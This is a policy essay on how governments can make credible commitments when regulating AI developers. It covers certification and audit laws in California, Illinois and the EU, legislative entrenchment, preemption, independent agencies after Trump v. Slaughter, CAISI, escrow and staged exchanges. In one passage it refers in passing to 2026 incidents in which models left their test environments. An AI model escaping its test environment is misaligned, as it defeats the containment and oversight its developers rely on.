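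Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch doesn't keep companies safe, and a simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose good tools cost a regulator 1 for each company it oversees, and companies behave safely whenever they face good tools. A regulator that buys the tools then catches nobody, so it earns no bounty and loses 1 per company. It would do better by not buying them, so regulators stop investing and companies stop behaving safely.

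Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays regulators every time, except when it finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. If the payment is g, a regulator with good tools earns g − 1. A regulator without them oversees unsafe companies and keeps its payment only if the government fails to notice. If the government notices with probability d, investing is worthwhile when

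g − 1 > g(1 − d), or g > 1/d

Any payment above 1 is enough if the government notices every failure, but the payment must exceed 2 if it notices half of them. Private certifiers therefore do not remove the need for a capable government, as Bova and colleagues also stress.

In one model, regulatory markets balanced safety against excessive regulation better than direct government control did when the risks were uncertain. But the markets still slowed companies unnecessarily when the risk was low and skipping safety work gave a large speed advantage. The model assumes that the government can enforce the scheme and keeps its payment rules fixed. A certifier that expected the government to end the scheme would have little reason to buy good tools, so certifiers face the same commitment problem as developers.

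### What California enacted

California's Senate Bill 813 at first closely resembled Ball's proposal. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version let the attorney general designate private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. If a developer's model had a certificate at the time of an injury, courts would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise. A later version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, had a state commission write minimum standards and more demanding "advanced" ones.

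Legislators removed all of this before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the California Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the agency designates as having expertise in assessing AI risks. The law does not require any developer to hire one, and the sponsor's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

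A developer that hires an auditor gets very little legal protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A judge or jury can therefore count a good audit in the developer's favour and still find the developer negligent. The law also states that it is not a state endorsement of any AI system.

The law sets no term for an auditor's designation. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending it, and must consider grounds such as conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. It must also review its criteria regularly as technology and state law change. Regular review is sensible for a new field, but nothing in the law lets a developer keep using the old criteria for a fixed period.

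Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405 on the same day. The bill creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of whether a company's controls meet California's AI laws must be registered. An auditor cannot assess its own work for a client, or assign anyone to an audit who had an important role in the audited work at that client in the past 12 months. It must tell the client what it did not examine and keep its evidence for ten years.

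The registration law protects auditors more clearly than it protects developers. Before the agency removes an auditor from the register, it must explain why in writing and give the auditor a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law does not give developers the right to keep relying on earlier audits if their auditor is removed. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their own professional standards, which should increase the supply of auditors, though few accountants know how to test a frontier model.

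Under both laws the client may pay the auditor, and SB 813 prohibits payments that depend on the result. This prohibition removes the most direct incentive to approve a client, but a flat fee still pays a careless auditor as much as a careful one, which is the problem Bova and colleagues modelled. The threat of losing a designation or registration works somewhat like a vigilant incentive if the state discovers poor audits.

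### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. It was the third state law on large AI developers' safety practices, after California's and New York's, and the first to require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The audit duty applies to developers whose models were trained with more than 10^26 operations and who, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each year the developer must hire an auditor with proven competence and no financial interest in the developer. The auditor reports whether the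 developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any material failures and assesses its internal controls. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of suitable auditors, because firms that know auditing may not know frontier AI, and vice versa.

A favorable audit report does not give a developer immunity. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the act's duties add to those under other laws, and existing legal remedies remain available. Only the state attorney general can sue for the act's penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that an audit can reassure regulators and customers, but can also give regulators a "roadmap" to a developer's weaknesses and serve as evidence against it in court. Developers therefore have a reason to tell their auditors as little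 as the law allows, but the act entitles auditors to all the material they reasonably need.

Section 17 comes closer to a promise. Illinois's emergency management agency must list federal laws, regulations or guidance that match the act, including its requirements for incident reports and independent audits. A developer can declare that it will follow one of these instead. The state then treats the developer as complying with the act to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and any failure to meet that standard as a violation of Illinois law.

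No current federal programme seems to qualify, since the White House accord and the June 2026 order are both voluntary. If Congress passed a matching law, section 17 would spare developers a second set of audits. It would also protect the public if Congress later repealed that law, because the agency would have to update its list and developers would again have to follow the Illinois rules directly. But Illinois can amend section 17 like any other statute, so developers have limited assurance that this arrangement would last.

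### The European code of practice

The European Union offers developers of general-purpose models a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

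Under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, a developer can rely on an approved code to show that it meets its duties until the Union publishes a harmonised standard. European bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Following the code does not create this presumption, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

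The main benefits of signing the code are practical. The Commission has said that it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, while other developers must explain their own methods and can expect more questions. It must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the first year, which ended in August 2026, the Commission also promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

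The rules can still change after a developer signs the code. The act directs the Commission's AI Office to encourage updates to the code, particularly as new standards appear, and a harmonised standard could require different tests. The table compares the code with the American schemes.

| Scheme | Who checks the developer | What the developer gains | How long it lasts | How the developer can lose it |
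|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ball's proposal** | A private body that a government commission licenses | Protection from tort claims over customers' misuse | As long as it passes yearly audits | It breaks the standards, or its certifier loses its licence |
| **California SB 813** | An auditor that the state designates | Evidence of care for a court to weigh | No set term | A court gives the audit little weight |
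| **California AB 1405** | A registered auditor | An audit under common rules | No set term | No legal protection to lose |
| **Illinois SB 315** | An independent auditor that the developer hires | Proof that it met the audit duty | One year | The next audit finds failures |
| **EU code of practice** | The Commission | A recognised way to show compliance, and perhaps a smaller fine | Until the code changes or a standard replaces it | It leaves or breaks the code |

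None of the enacted schemes has a counterpart to the backfit rule. They provide for people to check developers, which a certificate needs, but do not limit what a legislature or regulator may demand later. Perhaps it is right to set up the checking first, since a government that promised finality before anyone knew how to audit a frontier model would be fixing a standard it did not understand.

### Models that change every week

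Frontier models may change too fast for certificates to be useful. An airliner's design stays much the same for years, whereas developers update their models' weights almost weekly, according to Ball. A certificate for only the exact version an auditor tested would soon be out of date, and a yearly audit would miss about 50 updates. If the certificate covered every later version, it could protect a model that had gained dangerous abilities since the test.

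The standard can become outdated too. Ball points out that legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training missed some of the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run. Future models may learn continuously while people use them, which would leave no finished version to certify.

He therefore wants the law to certify companies. An auditor would examine how a developer tests its models, protects their weights, watches for misuse and decides whether to release an update. These procedures change more slowly than the models, so a certificate for them could last longer. Auditors in Illinois already work this way, examining internal controls and compliance instead of approving individual models.

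The incidents of 2026 in which models left their test environments give this approach some support. A certificate granted just before public release would have come too late to prevent harm from a model still in testing, but an audit of the developer's procedures could have examined how it isolated its tests.

But good procedures do not prove that a model is safe. A developer can run every test it promised and still miss a danger that none of them measures. Boeing had an elaborate, FAA-approved system for checking its own designs, and important facts about the MAX still did not reach the officials who needed them. In Illinois, the developer writes much of the safety framework that the auditor checks it against. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore lower its own standards and still pass an audit,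 if the new framework met the act's general requirements.

American regulation of medical devices combines the two kinds of check. Since 2022 the law has let a manufacturer ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself. The manufacturer can then update its software within the plan without a new application, but needs fresh approval to go beyond it. This works best when the manufacturer can describe the likely changes and test their effects. That is easier for a program that only reads X-rays than for a general model, because a single update to a general model could improve its skill at both biology and hacking.

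An AI certificate could still use a similar division. The regulator might promise not to add to a developer's approved testing and security procedures for three years, except to address a serious new danger. Each model that crossed a set level of capability would need its own assessment, with no promise about the result. The developer could invest in test facilities, staff and secure systems without expecting the requirements for them to change every few months, but it would still bear the risk that a model failed its assessment. The regulator might also have to keep the capability level secret, as the government does with its cyber benchmark.

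## Laws that bind later governments, and independent agencies

A certificate is only as secure as the law behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote its own backfit rule and can rewrite it, and Congress can change the commission's powers. A developer that wants a promise to outlast one government may therefore ask for a statute, or for a regulator that politicians cannot easily control.

### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

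Entrenchment means making a law harder to change than ordinary law. Constitutions routinely do this; an amendment to the US Constitution, for example, normally needs approval from two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. An ordinary statute cannot give itself the same protection. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), a case about Georgia's land grants, Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that for general laws "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature", but he protected the grants because he treated them as contracts.

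Legislatures have tried to bind their successors with supermajority requirements. In 2011 the British Parliament passed a law under which an early election usually needed the votes of two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons. In 2019 the government failed to get two-thirds, so Parliament passed a one-off act by simple majority to hold the election. In the US, President Obama's health care law created a board to limit Medicare spending. The law tried to allow Congress to abolish the board only through a single resolution, passed by three-fifths of each house by August 2017. Congress passed no such resolution by the deadline, but it abolished the board in an ordinary budget act in 2018, with fewer than three-fifths of the House in favour.

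In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2002) argue that American courts should drop the rule against entrenchment. They find no clear basis for it in the Constitution's text, and they see no good reason to stop legislatures from binding their successors by statute when they already do so by borrowing money, signing contracts and selling public land. They argue that a legislature that could bind itself could make promises that people believed. Courts could still strike down an entrenched law for the same reasons as any other law.

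John Roberts (a law professor, not the chief justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that each Congress has the same lawmaking power as the last, including the power to repeal. They feared that a temporary majority would lock in its programme and so keep governing after voters had removed it. Contracts also bind less strongly than Posner and Vermeule suggest. As the savings bank cases showed, a later Congress can override a contract if it is willing to pay, whereas an entrenched statute would remove that choice.

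If entrenchment were lawful, a defeated majority could try to lock in limits on AI regulation for decades. Republicans, for example, lost the US House of Representatives in November 2026 but keep it until 3 January 2027, and Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that they hope to pass their summer AI bill before then. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport suggested a compromise: a law could require a supermajority for its repeal only if the same supermajority had passed it. That would stop a departing majority from acting alone, but a broad coalition can also be wrong about a technology that changes every few months.

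### Why statutes last anyway

Most statutes survive changes of government because repeal needs the agreement of several bodies, which political scientists call veto players. In the United States these are the House, the Senate and the president, though two-thirds of each house can override a veto. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

Suppose in any year the House, the Senate and the president each have a 40 per cent chance of wanting to repeal a law, and their views are independent. The chance that all three want repeal is 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, which is close to the break-even risk of 6.2 per cent in the earlier investment example. If one chamber could repeal the law alone, the risk would be 40 per cent. In practice their views are not independent, because one party sometimes controls both chambers and the presidency, and the risk then rises a long way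 towards 40 per cent.

Congress can undo promises about money more easily than promises about conduct. Each year it can use a budget procedure, reconciliation, that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The July 2025 law that sharply cut parts of Biden's energy expansion passed this way. The procedure excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget, so a tax credit for a data centre's power supply is easier to repeal than a law on how developers test their models.

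The same obstacles make a promise hard to enact. If the law has a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date, they also make the promise hard to extend past that date, because the House, the Senate and the president must agree to renew it.

### Europe's high-risk rules as a test

The European Union has more veto players than most governments. A change to the AI Act needs a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament, and the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states with 65 per cent of the Union's population. Yet a delay to the Act's high-risk duties became law eight months after the Commission proposed it.

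The duties postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 are the costly ones. A provider must run a risk-management system, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, arrange for human oversight and assess the system against the act before selling it. For AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, the duties start in August 2028. The Commission had first proposed starting the duties once technical standards were ready, and no later than these dates. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan around.

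Veto players protect a law only when they disagree about it. In this case, few of those with a veto wanted to use it, because the standards were late and many governments worried that European companies were falling behind.

Firms that had prepared early received no compensation, though their direct loss was less than the amount they had spent. A firm that spent €1 million on compliance sixteen months too soon could have invested the money in the meantime. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, spending early cost it about €100,000, plus the running costs of a compliance system the law did not yet require. Some of the work is still useful because customers ask for it, but a firm that guessed at the final standards may have to redo part of it.

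The early firm's loss relative to competitors can be much larger, because a rival that waited may never have to spend the €1 million, thanks to the exemption for systems already on the market. The early firm also has to judge whether the December 2027 date will hold, since the Union may postpone the duties again.

### Telephone licences in five countries

Where one party usually controls the legislature, a statute gives investors little protection, so they need another safeguard. Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, studied how countries provided one. They compared telephone networks, which a company cannot move or repurpose once it has built them, in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom.

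Levy and Spiller separated two parts of regulation that economists had often treated as one. Regulatory incentives are the rules on prices, subsidies and competition. Regulatory governance is the set of limits on how officials can use and change those rules. Levy and Spiller found that quite different pricing rules could work well if governance met three conditions: the rules limited the regulator's discretion, there were limits on changing the rules, and an institution such as a court enforced both limits.

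| Country | Main restraint on the government | What happened to investment |
|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | A licence that the regulator could amend only with the company's consent or after an outside inquiry | It continued at a high level after privatisation in 1984 |
| **Jamaica** | From 1988, a licence that promised a return of 17.5 to 20 per cent on shareholders' capital and that courts could enforce | It recovered, after a period of wide official discretion that had ended in nationalisation |
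| **Chile** | Detailed pricing rules in a statute, with arbitration of disputes | It rose sharply after privatisation |
| **Argentina** | Few, since presidential decrees set much of the framework | It rose, but customers paid high prices |
| **Philippines** | Few, since regulators had wide discretion | It came in bursts, when the main company had friends in power |

A single party could control parliament in Britain and Jamaica, but companies trusted the courts. Jamaica's final court of appeal sat in London. In both countries a licence worked much like a contract, so ministers who wanted new terms had to negotiate. Chile needed such licences less because its political system made a detailed statute difficult to change.

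Five countries are too few to prove that institutions caused the investment. Governments that wanted private investors may also have been more willing to accept limits, and all five were responding to rapid changes in telephone technology. Jamaica gives the best evidence because the country, the courts and, for a long time, the main company stayed the same while the rules changed. Levy and Spiller also admitted that a country with weak institutions may need rigid rules to attract investment, even though such rules can be inefficient.

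Requiring a firm's consent to licence changes can protect the firm, but a later government may remove the requirement. In 1999 the Jamaican government wanted to end the telephone monopoly years before the licence expired, and it negotiated a phased end with the company. British energy companies once had a similar right to refuse changes to their licences. In 2011 the government replaced that right with a right of appeal, so the regulator can now change a licence first and defend the change afterwards.

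A developer would like a licence that no one could amend without its agreement. This would be dangerous for safety duties, because the developer could refuse a test for a newly discovered risk. The older British arrangement for telephone licences suits AI better. If a telephone company refused a change, the regulator could ask the competition authority to investigate, and could impose the change if the authority found that the public interest required it.

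### Preemption as a promise of stable rules

American developers have mostly looked to preemption for stability. The Constitution makes valid federal law superior to state law, so Congress can stop all fifty state legislatures from adding duties on a subject, but it cannot stop a later Congress from adding them. Preemption therefore replaces many small risks of change with one large one, because a single amendment to the federal law could change a developer's duties nationwide. If Congress later lifted the preemption, state laws that had not been repealed could apply again.

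The public faces a different risk, which is that federal law displaces state duties and a later administration does not enforce the federal ones, leaving neither enforced. How much this matters depends on whether Congress sets a ceiling or a floor for state protections. A ceiling is meant to give developers stability by preventing states from requiring more than federal law does. Under a floor, the public is promised a minimum level of protection, but any state can impose stricter duties on developers.

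OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for a federal law in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress adopts the provisions shared by the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as a national standard. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) puts more conditions on overriding state laws.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
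|---|---|---|
| **When should federal law displace state law?** | Once a comprehensive federal framework is in place | Only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework |
| **Which state laws should give way?** | Those that regulate the same frontier safety risks | Only those covering functions that Congress expressly takes over, with doubts resolved in the states' favour |
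| **What happens to liability?** | No "blanket safe harbors" | Compliance brings no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability |
| **Can the government block a release?** | No. A federal body tests the model and recommends changes, and the developer decides | Possibly. Options include a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |
| **What protects the developer?** | A legal deadline for the test, after which it may release the model | Options include a list of permitted grounds, enforcement only through the courts and fast judicial review |

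OpenAI's plan offers developers the firmer promise. The government could test a model but never block its release, and no state could set stricter rules for the same risks. The plan's wording rules out blanket protection from liability but leaves room for partial protection. The plan would still require yearly audits, reports of serious incidents and protection for employees who report dangers.

Anthropic's framework gives the public more protection against a loosening of the rules. A weak federal law would not displace state law, so victims could still sue under it. But developers would have less certainty, because courts would have to decide whether each state law fell within a function that Congress had taken over. Anthropic does not choose among its options for blocking a model, and says there is "much room for debate". Its list of grounds for agency action would work somewhat like a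 finality rule. The agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, or if an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, but not on its own opinion that a model was dangerous.

### Where Congress stands in December 2026

As of 2 December, Congress had not enacted either plan or any other comprehensive AI law, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The main attempt began on 4 June, when Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would have required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The transparency and audit duties and the freeze on state laws would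 all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Tying the two together is sensible, because neither side would stay bound after the other was released. But three years is short for an investment. The $400 million annual benefit in the earlier example is worth only $1.03 billion today if it lasts three years. To justify spending $2 billion, a developer would have to believe that Congress was at least 59 per cent likely to renew it for another seven years. States object that three years is too long. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill the White House opposed, told Keith's panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

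The sponsors split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven passed the House Science Committee in July but none had reached the full House by mid-September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which the House sent to its Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill provides for audits and incident reports and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

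Lau and colleagues report that, after the election, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. They also report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her change to make the federal standard a floor rather than a ceiling for state laws. Democrats will still need at least four Republican senators to end debate. They will also need President Trump's signature, because overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. He is unlikely to welcome a bill that lets stricter state laws survive, since the White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

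A law passed under these conditions would probably last, because repealing it would take the same kind of cross-party agreement. But these conditions also make it quite likely that no law will pass before the next presidential election.

The executive branch has tried to preempt state AI laws without Congress. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement. The statement would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever they conflict with federal regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such power. By then Colorado had replaced its act with a weaker one, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against the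 original. Developers got lighter duties, but no assurance that the state would not tighten them again.

### Giving the promise to someone else

A government that cannot trust itself to keep a promise can delegate the decision to an independent agency that will keep it. The agency has its own mandate, and its leaders serve fixed terms and do not need to win elections. In the earlier reputation formula, the largest temptation a government would resist was worth about nine years of the benefits of cooperation, and the chance of losing office reduced this to three. Officials who stay in their posts when the government changes have more reason to value the later years of cooperation.

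Central banks are the standard example of independent agencies. Politicians are tempted to lower interest rates before an election, and people who expect this demand higher wages and prices, so inflation rises without any lasting gain in jobs. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation from 1955 to 1988, with no worse growth or unemployment.

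That comparison does not show what caused what. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with a strong financial industry opposed to inflation get both low inflation and an independent bank. On his account, a government that copied the German central bank's statute would gain little. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries once they allowed for other differences, such as openness to trade and past inflation. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) reviewed 59 studies and found that journals had favoured positive results, but that independence still had a real effect on inflation after correcting for this.

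In May 1997 Britain's new Labour government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Over the following weeks, the inflation that investors expected, as measured by government bond prices, fell by about half a percentage point. Little else about the British economy changed in that time, although investors may also have taken the announcement as a sign that the new ministers were more cautious than expected.

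An agency can also be independent in law but not in practice. A central bank governor may have a fixed term, for example, but routinely leave when a new president takes office. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied central banks in 72 countries and found that stronger legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often governments replaced the governor was a better predictor of inflation.

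In *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005), Fabrizio Gilardi measured the legal independence of agencies in 17 Western European countries and seven sectors, using features such as the length of terms and the rules on dismissal. Governments gave more independence to regulators of utilities such as telephones and electricity, where investors fear hold-up, than to regulators in fields such as food safety. Governments facing fewer veto players also gave regulators more independence, which suggests that independent agencies and veto players substitute for each other. His data show where governments thought they needed credibility, but not whether investors believed them or whether the agencies kept their promises.

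Anyone can check a central bank's performance by comparing inflation with a target of 2 per cent. No comparable figure shows whether an AI safety regulator is doing its job, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was keeping its promises or had quietly abandoned them.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In the United States, the main legal protection for independent regulators was a rule that the president could dismiss their leaders only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this rule for the FTC in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In early 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members without claiming such cause, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

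On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to end FTC commissioners' protection from being removed without cause, overruling what remained of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people who use it on his behalf. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the Court regards all of this as executive work.

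The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar bodies at any time. One is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate power grid. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have similar legal protection, and Trump had already dismissed one of them in 2025. The assurance that the backfit rule gives a developer therefore depends partly on the president.

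Congress had given these commissions wide powers on the understanding that no president would control them. The Court's decision removed their independence but left those powers in place. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, noted that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take the powers back.

The Federal Reserve is the main exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court sided with a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked in dissent why only monetary policy should escape the rule. A new AI regulator has no such tradition. Congress can keep an independent central bank, the institution that provides the best evidence on delegation, but it probably cannot give an AI regulator the same independence.

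The Court also left open whether judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary can keep their protection. One is the Court of Federal Claims, where a developer would sue over a broken federal contract.

Congress can still make an agency slower to change course. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority vote, which would give the minority party a say. The Senate could also refuse to confirm new members. These measures prevent action, so they protect a developer against sudden new duties but do little for the public if a government wants the agency to do nothing. After Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases for most of that year.

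### What this means for CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models under agreements with their developers, has almost none of the protections that make delegation credible. It is an office inside NIST that no statute created, so the commerce secretary can rename it, redirect it or close it, and has already done the first two. The administration pushed out its director, Collin Burns, in 2026 after four days. No law gave him a fixed term or required officials to state a reason. Cukierman and colleagues treated rapid turnover of central bank governors as a sign of low independence, and by that standard Burns's tenure suggests the center has very little.

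CAISI's funding is no more secure. The Federal Reserve pays its costs out of its own income, but CAISI depends on what Congress and the Commerce Department allow it each year. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in the 2024 budget. The Great American AI Act draft would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

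If a statute established the centre, a later commerce secretary could not close it without Congress's approval, and the law could set its duties and require it to publish results. It is less certain that a statute could protect the director from dismissal. The commerce secretary would presumably appoint the director, which would make the post an inferior office in legal terms. Older cases let Congress limit the dismissal of some inferior officers with narrow duties, but the Court did not say in *Slaughter* whether Congress can still do so.

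Whether Congress can make CAISI independent of the president may depend on how much power the centre has. The Court said that an agency uses executive power when it enforces a congressional mandate against private parties. A centre that only measures models and reports its findings therefore has a better claim to independence than one that can fine a developer or block a release. Congress may be unable to give CAISI strong enforcement powers and also keep it outside the president's control.

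OpenAI's plan comes closer to the weak regulator, since CAISI could not stop a release. But OpenAI also wants CAISI's director to report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official, which would bring CAISI more attention and money, and more political control. OpenAI also proposes a deadline for tests. If CAISI missed it because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect developers from a government that delays tests to extract concessions, but it would also let an administration effectively end compulsory testing by cutting CAISI's budget, without asking Congress to repeal anything.

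If no model could go on sale until CAISI had tested it, the same budget cut would stop releases altogether. Developers would then have a strong interest in seeing the centre properly funded, but they would also be much more exposed to hold-up.

Under Anthropic's option of enforcement through the courts, the agency would still answer to the president, but a federal judge with life tenure would decide whether to block a model. This would protect developers from a hostile administration better than it would protect the public from a passive one, because a court cannot act until the agency brings a case. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time, issue an emergency order.

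Congress could also require the president to explain a dismissal in advance, but recent experience with such rules is discouraging. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct in federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

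*Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so it does not prevent a state from creating an AI commission whose members serve fixed terms. State constitutions differ on how far a governor can control such a body. A federal ceiling on frontier safety rules could leave a state commission with little to enforce, and would concentrate regulation in a federal government that can no longer easily promise an independent regulator. This is an argument for a federal floor instead, which would let states set stricter rules. Developers will not like that, because a commission in a large state could keep its promises to them and still require more than Congress does.

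## Raising the cost of reversal: compensation, supporters and treaties

Congress can repeal almost any promise to AI developers, and since *Slaughter* the president can dismiss most of the officials who might have kept one. But the government can still arrange to lose something if it breaks its promise. It can hand money to a third party, build up groups that would fight a reversal, or accept penalties from foreign courts and other governments. The nuclear waste damages show that a penalty may change little if it arrives late and comes out of another budget.

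### Money out of the government's reach

A fund protects a developer only if the government cannot easily take it back or refuse to spend it. American nuclear plant owners paid fees for waste disposal into the Nuclear Waste Fund, a Treasury account that officials can spend from only with Congress's approval. The fund still holds more than $40 billion. By contrast, regulators generally require the same owners to keep the money for dismantling their reactors in trusts outside the owners' control.

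Escrow can work even between enemies, as it did when the United States and Iran used it to end the hostage crisis in January 1981. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England, which paid the money out once Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran. A further $1 billion went to a Dutch bank to pay Americans who won claims against Iran at a new tribunal in The Hague. Iran agreed to replenish this account whenever it fell below $500 million. The tribunal awarded Americans more than $2 billion, which they could collect without having to find Iranian property to seize.

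A bank is a weaker safeguard when it works for the government. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency granted $20 billion to eight non-profit groups to finance clean energy, and the money was in accounts at Citibank when President Trump returned to office. In February 2025 officials asked Citibank to freeze the accounts. Citibank, which held the money as the Treasury's financial agent, was poorly placed to refuse and froze them. The agency cancelled the grants in March. A trial judge sided with the groups, but a divided appeals panel ruled in September that their claims were contract disputes that belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. The full appeals court later agreed to rehear the case.

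A developer would therefore want the money held by a body that takes no instructions from the Treasury and released only under a written test. The $0.69 billion reversal payment in the earlier investment example could be held in such an account. Congress would have to approve the whole sum at the start, but the money could earn interest and would return to the Treasury if the government kept its word.

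### Delivery in stages

The two sides can also reduce the deposit they need by splitting the exchange into small steps. Suppose a developer agrees to do safety work that costs it $2 billion and is worth $4 billion to the government, in return for computing credits that cost the government $2.4 billion to supply. If the developer does all the work first, the government can save $2.4 billion by withholding the credits.

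Now divide the exchange into ten equal stages. The developer does $200 million of work, receives $240 million of credits and only then starts the next stage. By stopping, the government saves at most $240 million, and it loses the net benefit of $160 million from each stage still to come. In general, let C be the cost of all the credits, W the value of all the work to the government and n the number of stages. If the government stops after receiving the work for stage k, its gain is

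[C − (n − k)(W − C)]/n

Stopping in the first of the ten stages would cost the government $1.2 billion. In the last two stages, however, so little future work remains that the government gains by stopping. A developer that foresees this will not do the ninth stage's work, which gives the government reason to stop a stage earlier, and so on back to the first stage. Cooperation breaks down in the same way when both sides know its final year.

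A deposit solves this problem. If the government forfeits slightly more than $240 million whenever it stops, it never gains by stopping, even in the final stage. With a single delivery, the deposit would have to exceed $2.4 billion. The table assumes that checking each stage costs $5 million.

| Number of stages | Most the developer can lose | Deposit must exceed | Total cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
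| 1 | $2bn | $2.4bn | $5m |
| 4 | $500m | $600m | $20m |
| 10 | $200m | $240m | $50m |
| 40 | $50m | $60m | $200m |

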